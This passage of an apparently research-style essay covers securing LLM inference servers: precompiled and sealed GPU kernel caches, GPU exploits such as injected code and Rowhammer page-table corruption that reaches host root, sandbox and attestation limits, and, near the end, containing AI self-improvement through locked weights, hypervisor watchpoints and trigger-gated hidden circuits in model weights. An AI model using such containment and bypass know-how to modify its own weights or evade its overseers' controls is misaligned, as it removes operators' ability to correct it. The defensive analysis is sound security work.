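Most of this compilation depends on the model and the hardware rather than on users' requests, so an operator can do it on a build machine. PyTorch has two ways to do this. The older one, AOTInductor, takes a model that the developer has exported as a graph and produces a package that runs without Python. The package includes a shared library and CUDA binary files.

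The drawbacks come from how much the developer has to decide in advance. In the example in PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025), the batch size can vary from 1 to 1,024 because the developer declared that range, but every other dimension must be the same as at export. The compiled code checks the input sizes only if the operator sets an environment variable. Signing the package also doesn't make the kernel accept the library inside it, because PyTorch's loader normally unpacks the library into a temporary folder first. The operator has to unpack the package during the build and put the library itself on the approved list.

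The newer route stays within Python. PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) describes a function, aot_compile, that does all the work in advance, including Triton's part and the timing of alternatives. Another process can load the saved result without compiling anything, and a build machine can compile for a different type of device. The function does not accept code that torch.compile cannot capture as a single graph, and the result normally works only for the shapes it was compiled with. In September 2026 PyTorch still called the feature experimental. vLLM's source already includes support for loading precompiled functions from disk, so the approach is moving into general-purpose engines.

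A developer can also avoid generated code by shipping only prebuilt GPU kernels. Red Hat (2026) points out that these are ordinary files in the container image, alongside PyTorch and vLLM, so the tools that scan and approve images already cover them. llama.cpp works largely this way on NVIDIA GPUs. Its developers write the GPU kernels by hand, and whoever builds the program compiles them. The same build runs any model whose architecture it supports, provided the build contains machine code for the GPU. An engine for many models can therefore work without a run-time compiler, but its developers must write and tune code that a compiler would otherwise generate.

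For a company with many models, the number of combinations is the larger burden. Twenty models on three types of GPU, each split across GPUs in two ways, need 120 compiled packages. The company must rebuild most of these whenever it updates PyTorch or the engine.

### A separate compiler that signs its output

If the operator can't predict every combination, a separate process can compile code on demand. The engine requests the code it needs, the compiler process builds and signs a library, and the operating system kernel checks the signature when the engine loads it. The engine then needs neither a compiler nor permission to start programs.

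This only helps if the compiler process restricts its input. If it accepts source code from the engine, an attacker who controls the engine can submit hostile source and receive a validly signed library. The compiler process should accept only the name of an approved model and a set of options, then generate the graph from its own copy of the engine. On-demand signing also weakens attestation. A customer can check the programs on a server against a published list of approved ones, but a newly compiled library won't be on that list unless the operator publishes each new library before using it.

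Existing tools sign compiled code in bulk. Model Cache Vault, which Red Hat (2026) introduced in January, packs compiled GPU kernels into a container image, which an operator can sign and verify with a tool named Cosign. Cosign checks the image as a whole but does not make the operating system's kernel check each file again when the engine reads it, so the unpacked files must be kept where nobody can alter them.

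### Sealing the cache

The most practical way to avoid compiling code on vLLM's serving machines is to let vLLM compile once on a trusted machine and give the serving machines a read-only copy of the cache. vLLM's documentation recommends copying the whole cache folder to other machines to save time. To make the copy a security measure, the operator puts it on a dm-verity-protected volume, approves the libraries in it, and removes the compilers from the serving machines.

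Caches do not provide this protection by themselves. Triton finds a saved GPU kernel by its folder's name, which is a hash of the kernel's source, the compiler's version, the options and the type of GPU. The hash doesn't cover the compiled kernel (the cubin), so someone can replace that file without changing the folder's name. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* warns that Triton loads the match without further checks. It says that the potential for outright exploitation is unclear, but that crashes and corrupted results are likely to be easy to cause. Triton also has a debugging setting, controlled by an environment variable, that makes it load replacement code from another folder, so the operator has to control the engine's environment variables too.

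Replicate, a company that hosts models, instead lets its containers add to the cache. When a container shuts down normally, it saves its newly compiled code there for later containers to reuse. Staff don't have to build the cache, but a hijacked container might be able to leave code in it that later containers would run. A sealed cache has to be built on a machine that has never handled users' requests.

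A sealed cache has to match the software and hardware of the server that uses it. PyTorch checks that the saved files come from the same versions of PyTorch and Triton and, for NVIDIA hardware, from the same GPU. If something differs, the engine tries to compile, and on a machine without compilers it may fail to start. That failure is preferable to silently compiling unapproved code, but it means the operator has to test every configuration before deploying it.

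In return, servers that load saved code start faster. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, timed vLLM 0.10.1.1 with 22 models on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Loading saved code took 3 to 6 seconds, while generating and storing it took 11 to 21. A cached start still repeated TorchDynamo's part of the work, which took 4.86 seconds for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 5.97 seconds for the 13-billion-weight version. One small model took 20.32 seconds to start with a full cache, so a few seconds matter there.

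Red Hat reports that a filled Triton cache makes start-up about 30% faster, but its chart shows 3 seconds with the cache and 10 seconds without it. That would be a 70% reduction, so the 30% figure may be an error.

Compilation matters much less for the largest models if they load slowly. In LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), a model with a trillion weights took 528 seconds to start in SGLang, including about 495 seconds to load the weights. The developers then cut the loading time to 0.63 seconds by keeping the weights in GPU memory between restarts. That leaves the other half-minute as nearly the whole start, so any compilation in it matters more to operators.

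Recording CUDA graphs can take up much of the remaining startup time. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long vLLM took to prepare Qwen3-235B on eight GPUs, excluding the time to load weights. Even with a filled torch.compile cache, preparation took 650 seconds with 512 CUDA graphs and 62 seconds with none. The paper's system, also called Foundry, records the graphs in advance and saves them with the binary code of every GPU kernel they use. A new server restores them in 3.9 seconds, skips torch.compile, and generates tokens about as fast as it would without Foundry.

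Liu and colleagues built Foundry for speed, but it is also unusually well suited to enforcing a closed list of approved code. It identifies each saved binary by a hash of its contents, so an operator could sign the list of hashes and have the loader reject any binary not on it. The operator would also have to approve Foundry's own library, which intercepts the engine's calls to the CUDA driver and forces GPU memory into the same layout at every start.

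### The same memory at two addresses

Compilers that generate machine code directly in memory can satisfy W^X through double mapping. At the process's request, the kernel maps the same physical memory at two addresses, one writable and the other executable. The compiler writes instructions at the writable address, and the processor runs them from the executable one. W^X allows both mappings when it is enforced on each page separately.

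Double mapping reduces speed very little, but it gives up most of the protection. An attacker who can write to the process's memory and finds the writable address can change code that the process is about to run. Moving the writable view into a separate compiler process prevents this but makes communication more complicated. Neither version passes a signature check, because the memory isn't backed by an approved file. On a GPU, torch.compile doesn't need double mapping, because no step in the table needs memory that is writable and then executable.

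### Running without the compiler

An operator can also turn torch.compile off with vLLM's --enforce-eager option. PyTorch then runs each operation with GPU kernels from its libraries ("eager" execution), and the server starts sooner. In *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, eager models took between 0.3 and 5.2 seconds after loading to finish their first inference.

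The loss in serving speed is harder to estimate. Govedič and colleagues cite an average speed-up of 1.8 to 2 times on more than 80 models in PyTorch's own benchmark suite. Those models are ordinary PyTorch programs, and vLLM has less to gain because it already uses hand-tuned GPU kernels for the heaviest operations. They report improvements of up to 7%, 8%, 10% and 15% from particular fusions inside vLLM. These are best cases on particular models, and adding them up would exaggerate the benefit.

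The option also turns off CUDA graphs, although recording a graph creates no machine code. Liu and colleagues found that vLLM generates tokens noticeably more slowly without graphs. A test of running without compilation should therefore keep the graphs on. Otherwise, the slowdown from losing them will look like an effect of not compiling.

Turning off torch.compile does not guarantee that nothing compiles. In Liu and colleagues' tests, vLLM's default code for large mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token) relied on Triton when the weights were in 16-bit precision, and Triton compiles such code whether or not torch.compile is on. In the forum thread *True eager backend*, a user still saw signs of compiled graphs after switching to an eager setting. The forum's automated assistant suggested combining two options and added that the behavior might be a bug.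 Removing the compilers from the machine is a more reliable check than either option.

### What Private Cloud Compute proves

Apple's PCC servers show that a company can serve a large language model to the public without JIT mappings. But Apple designs the processors and wrote the software "specifically for hosting our cloud-based foundation model", so it knows the model and the hardware before each release and can prepare the code for both. It also protects the model files against changes in the same way as the programs, so nobody can swap in a model that needs different code while a server is running.

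Apple's announcement doesn't compare the speed of this system with one that can compile code while it runs, so the ban's effect on speed is unknown. It also doesn't explain how Apple prepares its GPU programs, which do not run from JIT mappings.

A company that hosts its customers' models has a harder job, because it has to support new architectures within days, on several kinds of GPU, and often with unusual number formats. The difficulty is knowing in advance every GPU kernel that the engine will request. Compile time is not the obstacle, since figures from Kabakibo and colleagues suggest that a build machine could handle a typical small model in under a minute. Kabakibo's team and Liu's team both tested servers that could compile any missing kernels, so their results do not show how often a sealed server would fail.

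A direct test would run the same version of vLLM on the same GPUs in three configurations: with its normal settings, with a sealed cache and no compilers, and with CUDA graphs but no torch.compile. It would need a few dozen models, including mixture-of-experts models and several number formats, and a few weeks of real traffic with at least one software update. Testers would have to clear every cache before each cold start, because leftover compiler results can shorten the measured times. This could have happened in the study of robot models, even though it reported the longest start observed.

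Throughput with the sealed cache should match the normal setup, because the GPU runs the same machine code. The most important measurement is how often the sealed server needs code that isn't in the cache. If that number falls to zero after a few rebuilds, companies that serve many models can ban run-time compilation with little loss of speed. If ordinary requests keep triggering new variants, those companies will need either a compiler that signs its output or an engine with a fixed set of GPU kernels. The uncompiled runs would give a first estimate of how much slower an engine with a fixed set would be.

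## Do the controls reach code that runs on the GPU?

A sealed cache keeps an engine from compiling new GPU kernels, but an attacker who controls the engine can still load their own. W^X and the usual signature checks don't prevent this, because the CPU never executes a GPU kernel and Linux treats it as data.

An NVIDIA GPU has its own memory-management unit, with page tables that the driver builds and keeps in GPU memory. Each process that uses the GPU gets separate tables, which keep it out of other processes' GPU memory. A Linux rule about executable pages applies only to the CPU's page tables.

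The driver is also a target. It runs in the operating system's kernel with full privileges, and every process that uses the GPU has to be able to call it. It forwards many requests to a small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's signed firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) decodes 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to that processor. Seccomp can do little to narrow such a large interface, because a process reaches the driver mostly through one system call, ioctl, and the specific command often sits in a structure in memory, which a seccomp filter can't read.

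### Writable code and executable data

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) report the most thorough public test of the GPU's own protections in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*. They examined five NVIDIA GPUs from four generations (the V100, RTX 2070, RTX 3080, A100 and RTX 4090), with drivers dating from July 2021 to March 2024. They copied the GPU's memory while programs were running and reconstructed the page tables from it.

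None of the five GPUs enforced W^X. A program could write to the pages that held its code, and the GPU would execute instructions from pages that held data. The GPU's page table entries have no bit that marks a page as executable, so the hardware can't restrict execution to code pages. They have a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset even for code. When the researchers set the bit themselves, the GPU blocked writes to the page. NVIDIA could therefore protect code from modification by changing the driver, but it would need new hardware to stop the GPU from executing data.

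Without these protections, the overflow attack that W^X was meant to stop works again. An overlong input can overwrite a function's return address, and the GPU then runs instructions from the input. Guo and colleagues also showed a code-reuse attack, which chains together fragments of code already in GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver library supplies such code to every CUDA program and always loads at the same address, even when the system randomises the location of other code.

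To measure the consequences, they ran an image-recognition server on an A100, inside a virtual machine, and planted an overflow in one of its GPU kernels. A remote user could trigger it with an oversized input, and the injected code overwrote weights in the model's first layer. Changing 10% of them reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small vision model, from 87.37% to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. A larger model, ViT, fell from 93.64% to 0.09%. The server kept its weights in GPU memory between requests, so all later users got the damaged model.

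Code reuse did less harm because the attacker could not choose the values written. Overwriting 10% of the layer this way left ResNet-18's accuracy at 87.14%. Accuracy fell to 10.83% only when the attacker overwrote the whole layer.

The study's main limit is that its bug was planted. The researchers did not find an exploitable overflow in PyTorch or any similar framework, although they cite an earlier survey that found 13 overflows in 175 GPU programs. Many GPU kernels also give an attacker little to redirect, because the compiler merges functions or keeps return addresses in registers. For *WarpGuard*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) audited 125 compiled GPU programs and found that 86 had no returns or indirect jumps that an attacker could corrupt.

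Code injection through a malformed request is therefore possible, but nobody has publicly shown it against an unmodified inference engine. An attacker who already controls the engine's CPU process doesn't need an overflow, because they can submit any GPU kernel through the normal interface.

### What NVIDIA has changed

Guo and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2023. Since then, NVIDIA's compiler has gained an option to insert stack canaries, which are secret values placed next to a return address so that an overflow changes them first and can be detected. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert found in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (2025) that these canaries are weaker than the CPU versions. The compiler leaves some vulnerable functions without a canary. A failed check doesn't end the CPU process, and the secret value changes only when that process starts, so an attacker may get many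 guesses at it.

The same paper, from March 2025, states that current GPUs do not support W^X. There is no public sign that NVIDIA has added it since, but there is little evidence about the newest hardware. The latest generation on Guo and colleagues' list is Ada, and Roels and colleagues experimented on an older Turing card. Neither team tested Hopper or Blackwell, the generations that include the H100 and B200, which now run many large models.

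W^X alone would not be enough. Roels and colleagues assumed a future GPU that had it and attacked using only existing code. They found 278 usable fragments in NVIDIA's runtime library and showed that these suffice for arbitrary computation. Guo and colleagues had earlier found 52 in the driver library.

WarpGuard, Santos-Grueiro's tool, is meant to stop this kind of attack without help from NVIDIA. It analyses compiled GPU code when the program loads it and inserts a check before each return or indirect jump that it can analyse well enough to protect. If the destination isn't one the program should use, the GPU stops. In tests on 77 compiled programs, WarpGuard made 52.2 million checks, and it blocked the representative attacks that Santos-Grueiro tried. It leaves unprotected any jump whose proper destinations it can't determine. It is also designed for programs that are not malicious and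 whose code is unaltered, so it complements W^X and signing but cannot replace them.

### Bit flips that rewrite the page tables

The GPU's page tables can separate processes only while the tables are correct. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can drain charge from neighboring rows until bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

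*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack targeted the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and produced up to eight bit flips across four memory banks. Flips in a machine-learning model's weights cut its accuracy by up to 80%.

The problem looked minor when only eight bit flips had been found. Hu, Brown and colleagues then found a much more effective method, described in *GDDRHammer*, that produced an average of 129 flips per bank. They surveyed 25 Ampere and Ada cards, and nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable.

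This team and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both used the flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. An unprivileged program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other processes' memory. *GPUBreach* used this access to extract cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library while the library was in GPU memory, which cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A signature check on the library's file would not have detected this change, because the file on disk stayed the same.

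Both attacks then reached the host. GDDRHammer gave the program access to all of the host's memory. GPUBreach gave it a root shell, the highest level of control over the machine, even though the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU is the circuit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. It restricted the GPU, but the GPU driver keeps some of its own data in the permitted area. The researchers corrupted that data, which made the driver write where it shouldn't in the host's kernel. The IOMMU does stop GeForge, a third attack published at about the same time, according to The Hacker News.

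These attacks require running GPU code on the machine, so someone who can only send prompts can't use them. An attacker who has taken over a serving process can run GPU code, and so can a neighbour who shares the GPU. GPUBreach lets either of them turn GPU access into control of the host, and it works even on a machine with a single tenant. A seccomp filter that allows normal GPU use would probably not prevent this, since the attack runs largely on the GPU and ends inside the driver.

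These results all come from GDDR6 memory with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit and usually detect two. Turning it on slows a GDDR6 card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, or nearly 3 GB on the A6000. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with ECC off by default. ECC is the best defence available, but attackers have beaten it on ordinary computer memory, because three or more flips in the same group of bits can escape correction. Many desktop and laptop GPUs don't offer ECC at all, and GPUBreach reports no other known mitigation for those.

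The largest data-centre GPUs, including the A100 and H100, use a different type of memory, HBM. The GPUBreach team knew of no Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM, but that doesn't prove they are immune. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun et al., 2023) had already reported bit flips in this type of memory on a test board. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that the problem may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. Some data-centre cards, such as NVIDIA's L4 and L40S, also use GDDR6. An operator should check each card's memory type and ECC setting, whatever market the card was sold for.

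### Memory that the GPU shares with the host process

A GPU kernel can also access host memory without flipping any bits. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a Linux feature, lets GPU code use the ordinary memory of the process that launched it, so programmers don't have to copy data between CPU and GPU memory. NVIDIA's open-source driver has enabled HMM by default since version 535 on systems with a recent Linux kernel and CUDA 12.2 or later.

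HMM undermines any plan that treats the GPU side of an engine as less trusted than the CPU side. Roh, Choi and colleagues showed in *GHost in the Shell* that a hostile or hijacked GPU kernel could locate the host process's data and take control of the process. They used PyTorch and Chrome's GPU process as examples. The attack works even if the program doesn't use HMM. W^X on the CPU still prevents newly written machine instructions from running, but an attacker can redirect the process to code it already contains.

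A sandbox around the host process would still limit what the attacker does next. Roh and colleagues also built a defence that works out which memory a GPU kernel legitimately needs and has the driver block access to the rest. They report negligible slowdown, but the defence requires recompiling the program and running a modified driver. For an engine that copies its data explicitly, it is simpler to turn HMM off with a setting in NVIDIA's driver.

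### How sandboxes admit a GPU

By default, a container has no access to a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides access as the container starts by adding the GPU's device files and the driver's libraries to it. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while handling an image that may come from an untrusted source, so bugs in the toolkit are unusually dangerous.

Wiz found two serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The first, CVE-2024-0132, let a crafted image gain access to the host's file system. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete, and a second fix followed in February 2025. The other flaw, CVE-2025-23266, let an image run code with elevated privileges on the host. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. Both had a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The container's restrictions on system calls and files did not protect against either flaw,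 because both were in the program that set the container up.

Even if the toolkit has no flaws, the process in the container calls the driver in the host's kernel directly. gVisor intercepts these calls, checks them against a list of known commands, and forwards the permitted ones to the driver. An attacker then can't reach the rarely used commands, but can still exploit a bug in a permitted one. NVIDIA changes the format of these commands between releases, so gVisor supports only specific driver versions, as Perot notes. An operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait until gVisor supports the new version.

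Llamafile doesn't attempt any of this and, as its documentation warns, runs without its sandbox when it uses a GPU.

With passthrough, the host assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The virtual machine's own kernel runs the driver, and the IOMMU confines the GPU to that machine's share of main memory. An attacker who exploits a driver bug gains control of the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's.

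NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a large GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units and a share of the memory. This separates tenants better than letting their GPU kernels take turns on the same hardware, but the separation is incomplete. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that partitions still shared part of the address-translation hardware and could signal to each other through it. Partitions that serve containers on the same host also share one driver.

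The table compares the arrangements by what an attacker gains from a flaw in the driver, which follows from where the driver runs.

| Arrangement | Where the driver runs | What a driver flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The whole host |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a filter | The whole host, but only through permitted commands |
| MIG partitions for containers | The host's kernel | The whole host and every partition |
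| Passthrough to a virtual machine | The guest's kernel | That virtual machine and its GPU |

### One tenant, one virtual machine

An operator of a serious inference service could reply that most of these weaknesses matter little in practice. If one customer has the whole GPU inside a virtual machine, no other customer's data is in the GPU's memory. An attacker who injects code, corrupts the page tables or breaks the driver gains control of a machine that held only that customer's workload.

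Passthrough is the best arrangement in the table because it works well against attacks between customers of a cloud provider. It would probably also confine GPUBreach, since the corrupted driver data would compromise the guest's kernel, not the host's. This is an inference from the design, as the GPUBreach tests used GPUs attached directly to the host and did not cover virtual GPUs or MIG.

It works less well for the users of a single service. A serving process handles many people's requests together, so one tenant may have millions of users whose conversations pass through the same GPU. In Guo and colleagues' attack, one such user sent an ordinary request to a server in a virtual machine, and everyone else got worse answers. The virtual machine also contains the model's weights and the API server through which an attacker could send them out.

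An attacker who controls the guest's kernel has privileged access to the GPU, so a cloud provider must reset the card and erase its memory before assigning it to another customer. Signed firmware helps because the card should refuse altered firmware when it restarts.

### What GPU attestation covers

Confidential computing on a GPU protects the workload from the machine's owner. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation, and it requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory that the host can't read, and data crossing the bus between the GPU and the host is supposed to be encrypted or signed.

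Gu and colleagues examined the system on an H100. Before the virtual machine uses the GPU, it requests a signed report containing 64 records, each holding a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or the configuration. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions. The virtual machine checks the signature, downloads reference values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

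The engine submits its GPU kernels only after that, so the report can't cover them. The paper doesn't say this outright, but it follows from the order of events and the report's contents. GPU attestation establishes that the card is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware, but not which programs the card will execute.

The virtual machine's own attestation report can fill part of the gap. If the operator keeps all GPU kernels on a read-only volume and the report includes the volume's root hash, a customer can check which kernels the engine started with. The check doesn't cover kernels that the engine compiles later, and neither report would show changes to code already in GPU memory. The page tables permitted such changes on the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested.

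Encryption and signatures on the path to the GPU wouldn't stop a hijacked engine's GPU kernels either, because they prove only that a command came from the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues also point out that the virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection.

The researchers found some weaknesses even against the attacker the system was designed for. The driver encrypted its commands to the card's firmware but left information about the queue of commands readable, and a hostile host could alter that information to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers could not determine how well the system protects the path that ordinary CUDA programs use, because NVIDIA has not published that part of its software. An engine's GPU kernels reach the card through this path, so it would be the most valuable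 one for NVIDIA to document.

### What would settle the question

To bring W^X to the GPU, NVIDIA would have to add an executable bit to its page tables and have the driver mark code as read-only. Run-time compilers such as Triton could still work, because they pass finished GPU kernels to the driver, which could place each one in a page that is executable but not writable.

That would stop injected code but not an unapproved GPU kernel that a hijacked engine submits in the normal way. Something outside the engine's control has to check each kernel as it arrives. A natural choice is the card's signed firmware, which could hash every kernel, reject those missing from a list signed by the operator, and add the list's hash to the attestation report. Gu and colleagues mention a similar system built in software, Honeycomb (2023), which analyses GPU programs when they load and validates them before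 they run. A signed list would apply the same rule to the GPU as Apple's trust cache, and would cause the same difficulty for engines that compile new kernel variants while serving.

GPUBreach is a reason to protect the page tables too, since an attacker who can rewrite them can presumably clear a read-only bit or set an executable bit. Guillotine proposes a lock for CPUs that fixes the executable regions in hardware, outside the page tables. The lock would avoid this problem on GPUs if a GPU maker adopted it.

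A test could resolve some of the uncertainty. Anyone with an H100 or a B200 and a current driver could run a harmless GPU kernel that tries to change one of its own instructions and then to execute a few instructions from a data buffer. If the GPU blocks both, NVIDIA has fixed the problem without announcing it. If it blocks only the first, the driver has begun to use the read-only bit, and operators of older cards could reasonably ask for the same update.

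Answering the Rowhammer question requires a survey like Hu and colleagues', run on cards with HBM and with ECC in its default setting. The survey should count corrected errors as well as visible ones, because steady corrections would mean that only ECC is keeping the attacker from corrupting the page tables. Repeating GPUBreach inside a virtual machine with a passed-through A6000 would test the single-tenant reply. If the attacker gets root only in the guest, passthrough with ECC on is a sound basis for isolating a GPU server. If the attacker reaches the host, a provider would have to give each customer a separate physical machine.

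## Does control of code restrain a process whose behaviour is set by its weights?

Suppose a server can run only the programs and GPU kernels on an operator's fixed list of approved hashes. The server's engine could still translate contracts with one set of weights and write software full of security holes with another, without any change to the list. In this respect, weights are like the scripts that a signed Python interpreter runs.

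The comparison may seem loose, since people write scripts and training produces weights. But researchers have also built weights directly from written programs.

### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built it so that researchers could test interpretability methods on models whose workings they already knew.

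One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Tracr gives an MLP the job of marking each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0. It gives an attention part the job of averaging those marks over the text so far. For the input "xacx", the compiled model computes these values:

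| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average from attention | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

These weights are a program in the ordinary sense, because a person wrote the source code and a compiler translated it. Lindner and colleagues concede that their models are not necessarily realistic, but say training could in principle produce such weights. *ALTA* presents a later language and compiler for the same purpose.

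Tracr builds small models from scratch, whereas *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiles an arithmetic circuit into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuit for Granite needs at most 1.33 million non-zero weights, under 0.04% of the model. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits got 99.17% right in Granite and all of them right in Qwen. They never activated on 10,400 prompts outside their domain, which included news articles, program code and sums with decimal points.

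Sah designed the circuit to stay inactive on other text so that the model would keep its other abilities. A hostile circuit with that property would pass every test that didn't include its trigger. Someone with a trusted copy of the original model could still find signs of it. Sah's method makes the model's layers wider, and the altered Granite produced the same first 48 tokens as the original on only 40 of 80 open-ended prompts.

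In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story-writing model into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a conversational model, adding 40 new layers in front of the original 24. The resulting model is 18.1 GB, about eleven times the size of 800 million two-byte weights, so it is easy to distinguish from the original.

They also describe Qwenputer, an earlier project that compiled a whole processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. An extended version can run a tiny language model written as a C program, but the outer model must generate about 53,000 tokens for each token of the inner one, which takes about 53 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. A general-purpose computer that an attacker hid in a model this way would therefore be very slow.

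### Fixed weights that run different programs

Even if an operator approves the weights, the program may arrive in the input. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it works as a simple computer when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. The input holds both the instructions and the memory.

Their simplest machine has one kind of instruction, called SUBLEQ, which contains three addresses, A, B and C:

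1. Subtract the number at A from the number at B, and store the result at B.
2. If the result is zero or less, go to the instruction at C. Otherwise, go to the next instruction.

With enough memory, a program made only of such instructions can carry out any computation, and a nine-layer transformer can execute these instructions. Another transformer from the same paper, with 13 layers, performs gradient descent, the standard training method, on a small network held in its input, without changing its own weights.

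*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers and adds a compiler for part of the C language. The default version has 4.7 million weights and room for 928 instructions, enough for a game of Snake (210 instructions) or a Sudoku solver (284). Both programs use the same weights file, with the same hash. Percepta's *Field Notes* reports a similar computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps.

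Giannou and colleagues warn that their constructions have nothing in common with how developers train real language models, so they are not evidence that an ordinary chatbot contains a hidden computer. The constructions do show that a hash of the weights file does not describe everything the model will compute. This is also true, to a lesser degree, of chat models, which can take on a new task when given a new prompt.

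### What weights cannot do by themselves

Weights only supply numbers for calculations whose order the engine's own code largely determines, and they do not issue system calls. Even a processor compiled into the weights has no disk or network card, so its programs can only influence which token comes next. Chawla and Dhiman's story generator relies on an ordinary program outside the model, which compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" to decide whether the user wants a story, and then starts the generator.

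A malformed weights file can exploit a bug in the engine, and the usual defences against memory corruption then apply. Otherwise, the code sets which actions are possible, and the weights determine which of them occur. If the engine sends text to a client that only displays it, output from hostile weights can mislead the reader or reveal other text from the prompt. If the same engine passes its output to a Python tool, the weights also determine what Python runs. Control of code therefore restrains the process by limiting the effects of its output, but does not change the output itself.

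### Can locked pages stop a model from improving itself?

Mickens and colleagues write that the lock on executable pages in Guillotine, their proposed hypervisor, prevents a running model from injecting new code "for the purpose of recursive self-improvement". This is true of CPU machine code, but a model's behaviour can change without new machine code, as the table shows.

| Event | Does an executable CPU page change? | Effect on the model | A check that could catch it |
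|---|---|---|---|
| The engine loads new weights | No | Can change every output | Comparing the weights with a signed list of hashes |
| The engine swaps an adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | No | Changes outputs for requests that use the adapter | A list of approved adapters |
| A bit flips in a weight | No | Ranges from nothing to a severe loss of accuracy | Error-correcting memory |
| The engine compiles a GPU kernel | Only if the compiler also builds a CPU library to launch it | Can change how the GPU computes the outputs | A list of approved GPU kernels |

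The most natural way for a model to improve itself would be to change its weights, and all the code for that may already be on the machine. vLLM, for example, depends on PyTorch, which contains the code needed for training.

Training may not be necessary. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a language model that writes the weights of a separate model itself, after seeing only ten labelled example questions. According to Sah, related work alters about a thousand numbers in an existing model. Writing a separate model's weights is far from a large model usefully rewriting its own, but both require only writes to data.

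Mickens and colleagues describe other defences that cover more than the lock does. A hypervisor core can set a watchpoint on any part of the model's memory, so it could stop the model core when something writes to the weights. The hypervisor core that handles requests to the GPU could also block changes to the weights there once they are loaded, but it would have to distinguish the addresses that hold weights from those that hold the constantly changing cache. Guillotine machines also reject connections to one another, so that several models can't work together to optimise themselves, and inspectors look for hardware that a model may have persuaded somebody to add.

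Locking executable pages is therefore a small part of what would be needed, and locking the weights would matter more. Neither would stop a model from improving through its input, for instance by reading notes it wrote on an earlier task, though the operator can at least delete those notes.

### Write-xor-execute for weights

Applied to weights, W^X would mean that a region of memory can be writable or in use for inference, but not both. An engine that runs on the CPU can come close to this today by mapping the weights file as read-only and then calling mseal, a system call available since Linux 6.10, to block later changes to the region's permissions. The file also needs protection, because later changes to it can appear in the mapped memory. Storing it on a dm-verity volume provides that protection.

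Weights are harder to protect in GPU memory, because the engine can normally write to that memory and NVIDIA's driver did not use the read-only bit on the cards that Guo and colleagues tested. A check when the model loads will miss any later change to the weights, whether an attacker or a memory fault caused it.

An operator could repeat the check at intervals. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 GB. Reading that from GPU memory at 3 TB a second takes about 50 milliseconds, although computing a cryptographic hash would take longer. The check should run outside the engine, because an attacker who controls the engine could make a check inside it report the expected result.

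A remote party can then use attestation to check which weights a server loaded. The operator lists the hashes of all the model's files and includes a hash of that list in the attestation report. A customer can compare this hash with that of a model that an independent laboratory has tested.

The value of this is clearest when a customer doesn't trust the provider to keep serving the same model. Sharif's draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force lists several problems to solve, including providers quietly substituting weaker models. The draft covers signatures for weights, signing keys tied to particular running models, and a signature on every output that records which model produced it. An output signature would identify the model but wouldn't show whether the answer was good.

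### Adapters loaded at run time

An operator who seals the base weights may still want to change the model's behaviour for different customers. The usual tool is a LoRA adapter, which adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W, the engine computes with

W′ = W + BA

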